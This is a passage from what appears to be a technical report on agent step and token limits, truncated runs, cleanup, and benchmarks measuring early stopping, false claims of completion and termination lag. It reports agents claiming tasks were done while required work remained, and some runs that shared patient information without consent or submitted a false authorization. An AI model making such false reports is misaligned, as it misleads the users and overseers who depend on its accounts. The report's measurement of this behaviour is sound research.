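| 500 | 45 | $1,540 | $34.22 |
| 800 | 18 | $2,296 | $127.56 |

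If a completed task is worth $50, the higher limit pays for itself in every row but the last.

However, the average cost per extra completion can be acceptable even when the later steps cost too much. Suppose that 50 of the 72 extra tasks finish by step 100 and the other 22 by step 200. Raising the limit from 60 to 100 costs at most $224, or $4.48 per extra completion. Raising it from 100 to 200 costs at most another $460, or $20.91 per extra completion. A developer who would pay up to $15 for a completion should set the limit at 100, even though the average over both increases is only $9.50.

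The flat price of $0.02 also understates the cost of the higher limit, because the agent rereads a longer history at each later step. Based on the token figures in the earlier cost table, it reads about four times as many tokens per step in steps 61 to 200 as in the first 60.

A developer who has only ever used a limit of 60 can't do this calculation. The logs show 720 completions and 280 truncated runs, but they don't distinguish the 80 slow tasks from the 200 hopeless ones. The developer can estimate the split by letting a random sample of the truncated runs continue. Continuing 50 of them to step 200 would cost at most $140, and about 13 should finish.

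### Where extra budget stops helping

Working downwards from a high limit is easier. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) simulated lower token limits by counting a run as a success only if it had succeeded within the simulated limit. For both models it examined, gains slowed markedly after about 150,000 tokens. One model had hit its limit on about 81% of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, and the other on 19%. A higher limit could therefore prevent at most 19% of the second model's failures. It might prevent many of the first model's, but some of those runs might have failed at any limit.

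Very low limits cause many failures by cutting runs off before they finish. *EpiBench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-turn research tasks, set limits of 5, 10 and 15 tool calls. Raising the limit from 5 to 10 increased success and sharply reduced the failures caused by the limit. Raising it from 10 to 15 brought little or no further gain. The paper attributes the remaining failures to problems in using evidence.

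On other tasks, agents keep benefiting from extra steps for much longer. In *SceneActBench* (2026), where agents act on 3D scenes, overall scores rose by 12.0 to 27.7 points between 10 and 150 steps. Scores on camera tasks rose by 51.3 points on average, while those for articulated objects changed by −3.0 to +6.1 points. The ranking of the agents also changed with the limit, so a developer who compares agents at 20 steps may pick the wrong one for runs of 150.

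A curve can also flatten because the agent stops before it reaches the limit. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, gave a search agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro a separate budget for each of its two tools, searching and opening pages. On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, the results were:

| Budget per tool | Correct answers | Searches made, on average |
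|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.3% | 7.87 |
| 30 | 10.5% | 13.77 |
| 100 | 12.6% | 14.24 |

The agent made about 14 of the 100 searches it was allowed. It usually ended the run itself because it judged that it had an answer or was stuck, and a higher limit cannot help such a run.

An agent's design can affect its success more than its decision limit does. *Programmatic Search Agents* (2026) tested an ordinary search agent on 128 questions with limits of 10 to 50 decisions. The agent had its highest success rate, 39.06%, with a limit of 10, but with so few questions, the small differences between limits may be due to chance. As the limit rose, the number of tokens the agent read in its final step grew from 31,700 to 141,600. A second agent, which could control how it processed the documents it found, did slightly worse than the first with a limit of 10 but beat it by 12 to 13 percentage points with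 limits of 30 and above.

In *Agent in a Bottle*, Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026) tested what happens without the cut-off. Their agents had to label millions of items with a budget of 5 million tokens. This was far too few to ask a model about each item, so each agent had to build a method that used fewer tokens, such as a small model or a program. Of 60 runs, 21 ended because they reached the budget. The team then repeated those 21 runs with the same stated budget but without enforcing it.

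Some scores rose a lot, such as Claude Opus 5's mean at detecting AI-written text, which went from 0.713 to 0.929 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But GPT-5.6 Sol gained only 0.074 on judging whether products matched a shopper's search, and still scored about half of what it did when judging products one at a time. The experiment probably overstates the benefit of extra budget, because repeating only the truncated runs gave those agents a second chance as well as more tokens.

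A developer could also set a spending limit at the point where handing the task to a person gives better value. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment in which METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, gave six models up to $10,000 per run to speed up the training of a small language model. METR estimated that human experts, at $150 an hour, spend about $2,500 for each 1% improvement. It then estimated the budget at which each model's returns equalled those of human experts, and the results ranged from $0 to $3,300. METR considers the human figure very uncertain.

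### Why limits go stale

A new model can change these figures even if the code stays the same. Suppose it can solve 100 of the 200 previously hopeless tasks, but needs between 60 and 200 steps to do so. With the old limit of 60, the developer would see the same 720 completions and might conclude that the new model was no better. Raising the limit to 200 would now complete 172 more tasks, still for at most $784, or about $4.56 each.

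METR tracks how quickly such changes arrive with its "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an agent completes half the time. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* gives at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview and between 11.3 and over 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was using. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the original measurements doubled every four months, and METR's November 2026 update added much longer tasks.

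The step limit need not double when an agent's time horizon doubles. METR points out that the horizon measures how difficult tasks are for people, not how long an agent works, and that agents often take fewer actions than people do. A better model may even finish the old tasks in fewer steps. The main reason to raise the limit is that users give a better agent longer tasks.

The developer needs to monitor how many runs reach the limit, and check again after every change of model. In its own evaluations, METR checks after the runs whether the model had enough tokens. Vercel's toolkit shows a warning about a run cut off at 20 steps only if the developer left the default limit in place. A developer who explicitly set the limit to 20 gets no warning when it becomes too low.

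### What a truncated run leaves behind

Ending the loop only stops the program from calling the model again. It does not undo the agent's earlier actions or stop anything the agent started that is still running.

In a hypothetical run, an agent is renaming a function used in 22 files. It starts a local web server to test the change, submits a long test job to a rented machine, and edits 14 files before reaching its limit. The code no longer works, because 14 files use the new name and eight use the old one. The web server is still running, so the next agent's tests may connect to it and check an outdated version. The rented machine keeps costing money until the job ends, although nobody will read the result.

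A step limit normally takes effect between steps, so each tool call finishes, but the limit may leave a change that needs several calls unfinished. A time-out can also interrupt a tool call and leave a file half-written.

Some effects lie outside the computer. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an agent's internal budget, mainly the tokens it generates, from its external budget, which includes the money, time and storage space its actions commit. One of the paper's test environments is a simulated warehouse where the agent buys stock. In a real warehouse, an order would still stand if the agent ran out of tokens just after placing it.

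### Cleaning up

Ordinary code should do as much of the clean-up as possible, because the model may have no steps left and may not remember everything it started. In outline:

```
save_snapshot()
outcome = "error"
try:
    outcome = run_agent(task, max_steps=60)
finally:
    stop_local_processes()
    cancel_remote_jobs()
    if outcome != "success":
        save_partial_work()
        restore_snapshot()
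```

The `finally` block runs whether the agent finishes, reaches its limit or crashes, but not if the machine loses power. The program should therefore add each process and remote job to a list on disk at launch, so that a separate program can stop any that are still running. Each remote job should also have its own time limit from the start, in case the cancellation fails.

A snapshot can restore files but can't undo actions such as sending an email. For irreversible actions, the agent can prepare a draft, and the program can send it only after the run has succeeded. If a truncated run may start again, the program also has to avoid performing an action twice. A common solution is to attach a unique identifier to each action so that the receiving system recognises a repeat. Vercel's toolkit does this for messages that a user sends to a running agent, and sending the same identifier again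 returns the first outcome.

**Checkpoints** save finished work so that a later run can continue from it. In the example of 1,000 tasks, restarting the 280 truncated runs with a limit of 200 would cost up to $1,120, compared with $784 for continuing them. Restarting can still be better if the agent has spent 60 steps pursuing a mistaken idea.

A checkpoint has to contain more than the conversation. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) recommends keeping the plan, the decisions and the versions of the code on disk. The simplest design Macedo describes is the "Ralph loop", which gives the model the same prompt and an empty history every turn and keeps all progress in files. Such a loop loses little when it stops between turns, because every turn starts from the files. Macedo also recommends giving parallel agents separate working copies of the code, which makes it easier to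 discard one agent's unfinished edits.

An agent can protect its result by producing a rough version early and improving it later. In the experiment by Sonthalia and colleagues, 21 runs used up their budget of 5 million tokens. By then, 13 had delivered the required output file and the other eight had delivered nothing.

**Reserved steps** give the model time to finish tidily. If the limit is 60 steps, the program might remove all tools after step 55 except those for saving, undoing and reporting. Vercel's toolkit lets developers change the available tools before each step. Its documentation includes an agent that must search in its first three steps, may analyse in the next three, and must call a summary tool from then on. If that tool returns a result, the agent has to keep calling it until it reaches the step limit. A developer can prevent this by giving the tool no code to execute, because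 the toolkit ends the loop when the model calls such a tool.

### Naming how the run ended

The program that started the agent needs to know why the run ended, because each reason calls for a different response. Macedo proposes five named end states: success, no-op, blocked, stalled and exhausted. With error added as a state of its own, a program could respond like this:

| End state | What happened | Reasonable response |
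|---|---|---|
| Success | The result passed its check | Deliver it |
| No-op | There was nothing to do | Record that and finish |
| Blocked | The agent needs information or permission | Ask someone |
| Stalled | Several rounds brought no progress | Change the approach, or hand the task to a person |
| Exhausted | The run reached a limit | Continue from a checkpoint if the task is worth the cost |
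| Error | A tool, service or program failed | Repair the fault, then try again |

Separate names also let the developer choose the limit well. If the program records crashes and stalled runs as "exhausted", the developer may raise the limit for runs that more steps would not help.

Macedo read fifty loop designs from a public catalogue and found that 74% named their end states. The designs come from people who chose to publish them, and Macedo did not run them, so the figure measures what these designers write down, not whether their agents end in the right state.

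### Telling the model how much is left

A model can plan around a limit only if it has information about that limit. Liu and colleagues added a short message after every tool result, showing how much of each tool's budget was used and how much remained. Accuracy rose by 1.0 to 2.6 points in all nine combinations of three models and three sets of search questions. With these messages and a budget of 10, the Gemini 2.5 Pro agent answered 12.8% of the BrowseComp questions correctly, about as many as the ordinary agent with a budget of 100, and the cost per question was 31.3% lower. The improvements are small, and some are no larger than the variation between repeated runs. The agent also received advice on how to search at each budget level, so the budget figures alone may not explain the gain.

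Agents that can see their budget can still exhaust it. Those tested by Sonthalia and colleagues could check their remaining tokens at any time and had been told that the program would end the run at the limit. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned keeping an eye on the budget, according to a summary of its reasoning. The agent then launched a script that called the model to label thousands of samples one after another, and the budget ran out soon afterwards.

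One reason may be that models are poor at predicting how much more of the budget a task will need. Lin and colleagues recorded complete runs by five models. They then replayed each run and, at every turn, asked the model that had produced it to estimate the remaining budget needed or declare the task impossible. In all four test environments, all five models underestimated the amount more often than they overestimated it. In runs that eventually failed, the models still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget had been used. On one set of search questions, three of the five never correctly identified a failing run.

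Stopping a run when the model declared its task impossible still saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, but it lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. If the same figures applied to the 1,000 tasks above with a limit of 200, the 208 failed runs would cost $832, and stopping early would save $233 to $532 but lose 16 to 42 completed tasks. At $50 per task, the developer would be worse off even with the largest saving and the smallest loss.

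Training can help agents work within a budget. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) studied small models that were shown their total and remaining budget at every turn. Without further training, the models struggled to succeed within the budget. Training that penalised exceeding the budget made them substantially more likely to succeed within it and to stay within it without being cut off.

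The form of the penalty affects whether an agent has a reason to rush. Consider an agent with two steps left and four steps of work to do:

- If any overspending earns a reward of −1, even for a completed task, the agent does better to end the run unfinished, which earns 0. Lamb and colleagues found that this penalty generally produced the strongest compliance with the budget.
- If the penalty starts at the limit and grows gradually with the overspend, finishing slightly late can still earn more than giving up. This kind of penalty most often gave the highest success rate within a particular budget.

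Something similar happens when models reason without tools. *BudgetThinker* (2025) found that a model trained with an earlier method, ThinkPrune, kept to its token limits better than the original model but often stopped too early and left part of its budget unused.

These experiments mainly measure success and spending, so they don't show how often an agent falsely claims to have finished when it sees its budget running out. A developer can reduce the incentive to make that claim by accepting "exhausted" as a legitimate report and asking for a list of the remaining work. The developer can also tell the agent that it has 50 steps but enforce a limit of 60, which leaves room for a small miscalculation.

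## How often do models stop before the work is done?

In two 2026 benchmarks of long tasks, most failed runs ended before reaching their limit because the agent stopped while required work remained. Some of these agents also reported that the task was complete. A **false completion** is a claim or signal that a task is done while required work remains. An agent that stops early but correctly lists the unfinished work has not made a false completion, so early stops and false completions need separate counts.

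### Closing the case too soon

Patient advocates help people get care that a clinician has already recommended. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested 14 models on this work, using 47 simulated cases based on real ones. In one, a woman's walker has broken beyond repair. The agent has to find out how her insurance covers a replacement, get a prescription, arrange delivery, confirm that the new walker has arrived and schedule a follow-up. It starts with only a few contacts and has to find the others by asking.

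An agent ends a run by calling `finish` with a summary of the case. It has at most 150 actions and can always see how many remain. Before the test, a checking program completed every case within that limit, using only the tools and information an agent would have, so no run failed because its case was impossible.

Each model attempted every case three times, for a total of 1,974 runs. Agents achieved all the required outcomes in 921 of them. In 744 of the other 1,053 (71%), the agent called `finish` with required work still unfinished. Another 219 (21%) reached the limit. The remaining 90 ended in some other way, possibly at a separate cap of 300 model responses.

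Few of these agents gave up without trying. In all but 3% of the early finishes, the agent had changed something in the simulated world, for example by placing an order. Of the 834 incomplete runs that did not reach the limit, 688 still lacked a required fact, document or status check, and 330 of those lacked nothing else. An agent that orders the walker but never checks whether it has arrived would fail this way.

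Two reviewers then read the final summaries without knowing the model, the case or the result. They judged whether each summary claimed that the case was complete, and other reviewers settled their disagreements. Of the 717 summaries that clearly claimed completion, 233 (32%) came from runs that had missed at least one required outcome.

The count of 717 is uncertain. The first two reviewers agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.48, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The count also excludes a further 34% of summaries, which mixed finished and open work.

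Claude Opus 5 was right 88% of the time when it claimed to have completed the work, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was right 30% of the time. Much of this gap comes from how often each model does the work. Opus 5 achieved all the required outcomes in 81.6% of its runs and Haiku 4.5 in 13.5%, so they would have been right at those rates if they had claimed completion after every run. A claim from Opus 5 therefore raises the chance that the work is done only slightly, from about 82% to 88%, while a claim from Haiku 4.5 roughly doubles it, from 13.5% to 30%.

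### Longer tasks, earlier stops

The cases in BABA-Bench vary in difficulty, but the benchmark was not designed to test how models do as the same kind of work gets longer. *SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) has 1,050 tasks of different lengths in seven simulated businesses. In the logistics business, for example, a short task has 16 passenger bookings and a long one has hundreds.

A program with fixed rules first completed every task. A task's length is the number of tokens in that program's tool calls and their results, and the tasks are sorted into five bands, from 64K (up to about 65,000 tokens) to 1M (up to about a million). Each agent could make as many tool calls as the program had needed, plus a margin for mistakes equal to half the program's calls that carried out business operations.

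Five models made 5,250 runs, of which 2,826 failed. In 2,558 of the failures (91%), the agent had submitted a final answer. Only 169 (6%) ended because the agent ran out of tool calls. GPT-5.6 Sol submitted an answer in 746 of its 855 failures.

Gemini 3.8 Flash showed the sharpest change with length. The last two columns below give medians for failed runs in which it had submitted an answer:

| Task length | Tasks completed | Goals met in failed runs | Tool calls left unused in failed runs |
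|---|---|---|---|
| 64K | 78.6% | 66.7% | 18.1% |
| 128K | 58.6% | 66.1% | 24.3% |
| 256K | 44.3% | 25.0% | 44.7% |
| 512K | 25.2% | 3.2% | 90.8% |
| 1M | 8.1% | 1.2% | 96.1% |

The allowance grows with the task, so a model that always stopped after the same number of calls would also leave a rising share unused. But Gemini sometimes did less total work on longer tasks. In the logistics business, it completed about 15 of the 16 bookings in the shortest tasks and about one of the 224 to 320 bookings in the longest.

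GPT-5.6 Sol followed the same pattern less steeply, with its median unused allowance rising from 8.7% to 53.9%. In one of the longest document tasks, it submitted a final answer after completing 11 of 81 pages and using 172 of its 1,715 permitted tool calls. The program requested confirmation and warned that the model could take no further action afterwards, but the model submitted again. The program had not yet replaced any of the conversation with a summary, so the model had not lost information in that way.

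The 746 submitted failures count runs that GPT-5.6 Sol ended too soon, but some of those runs may have ended with an honest report rather than a false claim of completion. The instructions allowed an agent to submit unfinished work and told it to state accurately what remained.

Models do not always stop early on long tasks. Grok 4.6 completed 52.4% of the tasks in the longest band. In one of them, it made 3,571 tool calls to complete 256 bookings and continued despite 170 tool errors.

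### What a larger limit could rescue

In BABA-Bench, 219 incomplete runs reached the limit, and only those could have benefited from a larger one. If all 219 had achieved every required outcome, the share of runs doing so would have risen from 46.7% to 57.8%. For SkillHorizon, the same calculation gives a rise from 46.2% to at most 49.4%.

How much a higher action limit could help depends heavily on the model. In BABA-Bench, all 87 of Gemini 3.7 Flash's incomplete runs ended before the 150-action limit, so raising it would have changed nothing. Inkling, from Thinking Machines Lab, used all 150 actions in 54% of its runs. Some of those runs might have succeeded with more actions, although Inkling completed only 7.8% of its runs overall.

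A tight limit can still stop runs that would have succeeded with more calls. Liu and colleagues studied runs in which the environment had rejected some of the agent's work and the agent needed room to correct it. On the shortest SkillHorizon tasks, only 13.6% of these runs had succeeded within the number of calls the rule-based program needed. With the extra margin, 70.8% succeeded. On the longest tasks, the margin raised success from 5.3% to 27.4%.

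When a model ends a run too early, a developer has to override the stop to continue the run, as Copilot's autopilot mode does by restarting the loop. A run with this override then needs a structural limit.

### Checking progress reports against the facts

An agent may stop early because it has misjudged how far it has got. Wang and colleagues, who also surveyed how frameworks end their loops, tested whether models can report their progress correctly throughout a task. They used τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent helps simulated customers with telecom and retail problems, and added one instruction. Every message to the customer had to end with one of four tags:

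| Tag | Stage of the task |
|---|---|
| NEEDS_INFO | The agent is still gathering information |
| READY | The agent is about to act, and nothing has changed yet |
| POST_OBS | Something has changed, but the task is not done |
| COMPLETED | Nothing remains to be done |

Before checking the model's tag for a message, a program determines the correct one by replaying the conversation up to that point in a fresh copy of the environment and reading the resulting state. Suppose a customer's mobile data is slow because of two faults. Before any repair, the replayed environment is unchanged, so the correct tag is NEEDS_INFO or READY. The program accepts either because the state alone cannot distinguish them. After the first repair, the state has changed but the connection is still too slow, so the correct tag is POST_OBS. Once the connection meets the benchmark's requirement, the correct tag is COMPLETED.

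The same method reveals incorrect stops. In one telecom run without a customer, the task required a speed of at least 200 Mbps, but the model called `done()` when the measured speed was 27.5 Mbps, and the run ended.

Accuracy depended on both the model and the stage. These are some of the results for telecom tasks:

| Model | Correct before acting | Correct mid-task | Correct after completion |
|---|---|---|---|
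| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 | 90.6–99.4% | 5.8–11.5% | 87.3–88.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, after removing a wrapper | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, after removing a wrapper | 99.6% | 100.0% | 48.1% |

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 gave the wrong tag about nine times in ten mid-task, but most such errors would not end a run early. Across the five models that did worst mid-task, 82–90% of the wrong tags named a stage that comes before the agent acts, and the other 10–18% claimed completion. If 90 of 100 mid-task tags are wrong, 9 to 16 of them would be false completions, and a loop that relied on the tag would stop at the first one.

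Four of the eleven models that ran the full set of telecom tasks included a tag at no more than about 10% of the points where one was due, so their accuracy is weak evidence of whether they could identify the stage.

### Why GPT-6 Astra looks worse at the end

GPT-6 Astra made the opposite kind of error. It identified the stage correctly at all 726 mid-task checkpoints but at only 48.1% of the 135 checkpoints after completion, where its wrong answers all named an earlier stage. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 showed a similar pattern, with at least 74% correct mid-task and at most 64% after completion.

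Part of the disagreement may be over what "completed" means. The benchmark counts a telecom task as complete when the phone and the account are in the right state, which can happen before the customer has tried the connection. Except in tasks that end in a transfer to a human, models that were accurate mid-task almost always reported an earlier stage until the customer said something that suggested the problem was solved. It would be sensible for a human support agent to wait for that confirmation.

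Another clue is that twenty of the telecom tasks require the agent to transfer the customer to a human. The benchmark counts these tasks as complete after the transfer, but the customer's problem is still unsolved, so a model that treats COMPLETED as "problem solved" would not use the tag. Wang and colleagues consider both explanations consistent with the data but unproven. They detected the customer's confirmation by searching for keywords, which can miss or misclassify a remark.

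The 48.1% also depends on how the program reads the reply. GPT-6 Astra put its whole message, including the tag, inside a JSON object. The strict parser expected the tag at the end of a plain message and rejected all of Astra's messages, so its official score was 0% at all three stages. The figures in the table come from parsing the replies again with the JSON wrapper removed. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the same change raised mid-task accuracy from 28.6% to 42.3%.

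The strict score measures whether an existing program could use the report, while the second score comes closer to measuring whether the model identified the stage, so neither is simply the right one. A loop built on the strict parser would never have received a stop signal from Astra, even if the tags inside the wrapper were accurate.

### Scripted tasks

Researchers cannot choose when a report is due in a live conversation, so Wang and colleagues wrote StageIF, a test of twelve scenarios with fixed histories. In one, a user asks the agent to move a meeting and then notify the participants. The model receives the conversation up to the point where the agent has moved the meeting but has not notified anyone, and it has to write the next message.

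At that kind of checkpoint, seven models gave a correct report between 0% and 34.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% to 97.9% when the task was finished. Reporting the wrong stage explains little of the drop, accounting for at most 13.6 percentage points of the failures at any stage. More often, the model left out the report or called the next tool instead.

A model that goes straight to notifying the participants has broken the reporting instruction but has hardly lost track of the task. The researchers also tried putting the correct stage in the prompt, which generally did not close the gap, as we would expect if many failures came from not reporting rather than from not knowing the stage.

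The models were also poor at staying silent. At a checkpoint after the final report, where any further report was an error, most of them sent one 90–100% of the time.

### When another system takes the last step

Across nine models, the rate of false completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% when the researchers took away a tool that the agent needed for the unfinished step and assigned the step to another system. The step was still undone, so COMPLETED was still wrong. In the meeting example, this would mean removing the agent's means of notifying people and telling it that a separate service would do so.

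The two changes were made together, so the increase cannot be attributed to the missing tool alone. The models may have been reporting only that their own part was finished. If so, many of the errors would be more reasonable, but they would still be just as dangerous to a program that treats COMPLETED as confirmation that the participants know about the new time.

Both changes occur in real agents, when a main agent hands steps to subagents and when a program with reserved steps withdraws most tools near the limit. A developer who does either should check the accuracy of the final reports separately, because a model that reports accurately with all its tools may not do so without them. Asking the model separately whether its part is finished and whether the whole task is finished would at least remove the ambiguity.

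### Asking for a signal has a cost

Requiring an explicit progress marker can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. Wang and colleagues ran eight models through the twelve scenarios from start to finish under two set-ups. In one, the model had to report its stage with a marker, which the program used to decide whether to continue. In the other, the run ended at the first reply without a tool call. The task completion rate was 13.0 percentage points lower with the marker (95% confidence interval 7.1 to 19.4).

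Premature claims of completion ended 1.6% of the marker runs, while missing markers ended 22.7%. Requiring an explicit marker adds a step that the model can omit, though it seems safer than inferring completion from the absence of a tool call. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the stopping rule, because only the marker set-up included the reporting instructions, which could have worsened the models' performance on the task in other ways.

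### What changes when an agent stops

In StageIF, a reminder at the end of the prompt slightly reduced the number of missing reports. The largest gain for any model was 9.3 points, while the gaps between unfinished and finished tasks were mostly between 29 and 89 points. Changing the models' reasoning setting changed the kinds of failure but did not eliminate them.

Two other prompts were present in every run of their benchmarks, so the number of early stops they prevented is unknown. One was SkillHorizon's "are you sure" question. The other was a line in BABA-Bench's opening prompt, in a list of guides the agent could open. It told the agent never to report a task complete on the basis of a promise and to confirm the outcome first. The 744 early finishes happened with that line in the prompt.

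A complete plan made far more difference. Vasudevan and colleagues gave two models a route that a checking program had already verified, listing the necessary steps, evidence and waits:

| Model | All outcomes achieved without the route | With the route |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 38.3% | 97.2% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 52.5% | 97.9% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had stopped early in 87 of 141 runs, now fell short in only four, so it evidently could keep working when it knew what remained. But the route is close to an answer key, which nobody has for most real tasks. A developer can sometimes supply part of it, such as a list of required outcomes, but the experiment did not test whether a partial list would help.

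The harness, meaning the program around the model, can matter as much. Liu and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 50 finance tasks in their standard harness and in OpenAI's Codex. Both requested medium reasoning and gave the model the same allowance of tool calls:

| Result | Standard harness | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 9 | 42 |
| Failed after submitting an answer | 38 | 8 |
| Failed after using up the tool calls | 3 | 0 |

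Codex let the model call business operations directly, used its own method of shortening the conversation, and had a different provider connection. Because all three changed at once, the experiment cannot separate their effects, but it shows that stopping early was not a fixed property of the model.

These experiments changed prompts and harnesses rather than training. Training may explain why some newer models give better mid-task reports, but those models differ from the older ones in too many other ways to tell. Training on progress estimates may also have a drawback at run time. Wang and colleagues cite RePro, a 2026 training method in which asking the agent for progress percentages during a task lowered its performance.

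### Why there is no single error rate

Even within one benchmark, the rate of false claims depends on the denominator. The 233 false claims in BABA-Bench are 32% of the clear claims of completion, about 22% of the incomplete runs, and about 12% of all runs. Someone deciding whether to trust a "done" message needs the first figure, while the last is more useful for estimating how many bad results will reach users.

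The spread is much wider across benchmarks. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), a study by Laksh Advani that Vasudevan and colleagues summarise, measured false success as a share of failures. It was 45–48% in the parts of τ²-bench where only the agent can change the environment, and 3% in the part where the customer can change it too. In AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps, it reached 75.8% among runs in which the agent had assessed its own work. The 3% figure may be low because a customer who has to try the repair also tells the agent when it has not worked.

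The rate also depends on what counts as finished work. In BABA-Bench, 254 of the 921 runs that achieved every outcome broke a rule on the way, for example by sharing a patient's information without consent. In a case about a mobility scooter, all 16 runs that achieved every outcome had submitted a false patient authorization. Claude Opus 5's success rate falls from 81.6% to 52.5% if a run must also follow the rules to count as a success. By that standard, more than 233 claims of completion might be false.

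A model can appear hasty in one test and cautious in another. Gemini 3.8 Flash abandoned long SkillHorizon tasks with almost all its tool calls unused, but in the telecom conversations it tended to report that work remained after the task had met the benchmark's criteria for completion. These results are compatible because the first measures when the model stops and the second measures what it says about the task. The work is also very different, since a telecom conversation involves supporting one customer, while SkillHorizon's business tasks can require thousands of tool calls.

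## How long do agents continue after the work is done, and can a convergence test stop them?

Coding agents often keep working for many steps after they have fixed the bug. *Termination Lag* (Cim, Topcu and Kandemir, 2026) measured this in four main settings, each pairing a model with a benchmark. In the typical successful run, between 35% and 60% of the steps came after the code was correct, depending on the setting.

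A program can cut some of this work with a convergence test, which ends the run once the output stops changing. The test can save money, but it doesn't guarantee that the run will end or that the result is right.

### Measuring the lag

The agents worked on SWE-bench tasks, in which an agent reads a report of a real software bug and has to fix the code. The benchmark then checks the agent's patch (its changes to the code) with tests that the agent never sees.

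A final score does not show when the patch became correct, so Cim and colleagues put a small program between the agent and the model. The program saved the current patch before passing each of the agent's requests to the model. After the run, the researchers applied the hidden tests to every distinct patch. The agent received none of the results, so the measurement could not influence its behavior.

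If a run has S steps and its patch first passes the hidden tests at step F, its **termination lag** is

TL = S − F

and the lag takes up (S − F) / S of the run. An agent that has a correct patch at step 30 and stops at step 48 has a lag of 18 steps, or 37.5% of its run.

| Model and benchmark | Tasks solved | First correct step | Last step | Lag in steps | Lag as share of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
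| Qwen3-Coder, Verified | 43.8% | 30 | 48 | 16 | 35% |
| Qwen3-Coder, Multilingual | 22.3% | 34 | 54 | 18 | 37% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Verified | 56.0% | 38 | 95 | 57 | 60% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Multilingual | 48.0% | 50 | 108 | 56 | 54% |

Each of the last four columns is a median calculated separately over the solved runs, so the lag need not equal the difference between the two columns before it. Verified has 500 tasks in Python, and Multilingual has 300 in nine programming languages.

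Two commercial models had shorter runs but a similar pattern. Claude Haiku 5.5 had a median lag of 10 steps (54% of the run), and GPT-6 Luna had a median lag of 6 steps (36%).

Agents spent most of the lag checking their work. They used 48–63% of the steps to run tests, write new ones and build the project, and another 15–29% to read files or review changes. Further edits to the source code made up only 2–6% of the steps, except for one model on a harder benchmark, where the share was 19%.

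Even rare edits can break a correct patch. Depending on the setting, 61–96% of runs that reached a correct patch kept it correct to the end. In most of the others, the agent broke the patch and then repaired it, but 1–8% of all runs that reached a correct patch ended with a broken one.

### Why nobody can save the whole lag

A perfect rule would stop every run at step F, which would save the whole lag and preserve the correct patches that some runs later broke. But F can be identified only with the hidden tests. The agent may not be able to tell a correct patch from a plausible wrong one until it has checked them, so some of the checking is justified. The lag is therefore an upper limit on what a rule that stops successful runs could save, and not all of it is waste.

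The percentages also cover only solved runs. Qwen3-Coder solved 22.3% of the Multilingual tasks, and stopping at the first correct patch would leave almost all its other runs unchanged. If every run were equally long, removing 37% of the steps in solved runs would cut total steps by only about 8%. For Laguna-XS.2 on Verified, the same rough calculation gives 34%.

Extra work can improve the result. Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, replayed about 6,000 recorded runs by eight open models and scored the intermediate patches with hidden tests. In 386 of these runs, Qwen3.6-27B worked inside an agent program called SWE-agent. Between the first time its own tests passed and the end of the run, 24 wrong patches became correct and 3 correct ones became wrong. However, in the runs where its tests passed at some point, the work after the first pass made up 66% of the cost.

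### Stopping when the same patch passes twice

A program can check the results of an agent's own tests, though these are weaker evidence than the hidden tests. Yang and colleagues tried a rule that submits the patch as soon as the agent's tests pass, and a more cautious rule that waits until they pass a second time on the same patch. The cautious rule combines a convergence test, which checks that the patch has not changed, with some evidence that the patch works.

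Both rules only end a run early, so the researchers could apply them to recorded runs and compare each shortened run with its own full version. This removes most of the chance variation between runs. In one set of tasks, detecting a two-point change in the success rate would take 56 tasks with this method and about 1,200 with separate runs.

In mini-SWE-agent, a simpler agent program, the cautious rule saved 22.8% of the cost over 386 new runs and lowered the success rate by 1.0 percentage point. Yang and colleagues had decided beforehand to accept a loss of up to 2 points. Their estimate was too uncertain to rule out a larger loss, so they did not establish **non-inferiority**, meaning that the rule lowers the success rate by no more than the chosen margin compared with running to the end. The rule had passed with an estimated loss of zero under an earlier scoring method, but that method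 missed some of the agents' changes.

In SWE-agent the same rule saved 54.2% and lost 2.8 points. The change in the success rate is

−(r × u × δ)

where r is the share of runs in which the rule fires, u is the share of those in which the agent would have changed the patch afterwards, and δ is the net share of such changes that turn a wrong patch into a correct one. For SWE-agent, 0.88 × 0.40 × 0.08 is about 0.028, or 2.8 points. In mini-SWE-agent the changes were about as useful, with δ at 0.07, but the agent made them in only 10% of the stopped runs. Over all its runs there, the loss was 0.3 points.

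With another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, later changes broke more patches than they repaired, so stopping early raised the success rate by 0.9 points. A developer can read r and u from ordinary logs, but measuring δ requires trustworthy tests that the agent has not seen.

The rule can also fail to fire. Several models rarely ran tests that the detector recognised, or those tests rarely passed. GLM-4.7-Flash reached its step limit in half of its runs, but the cautious rule fired in only 3%.

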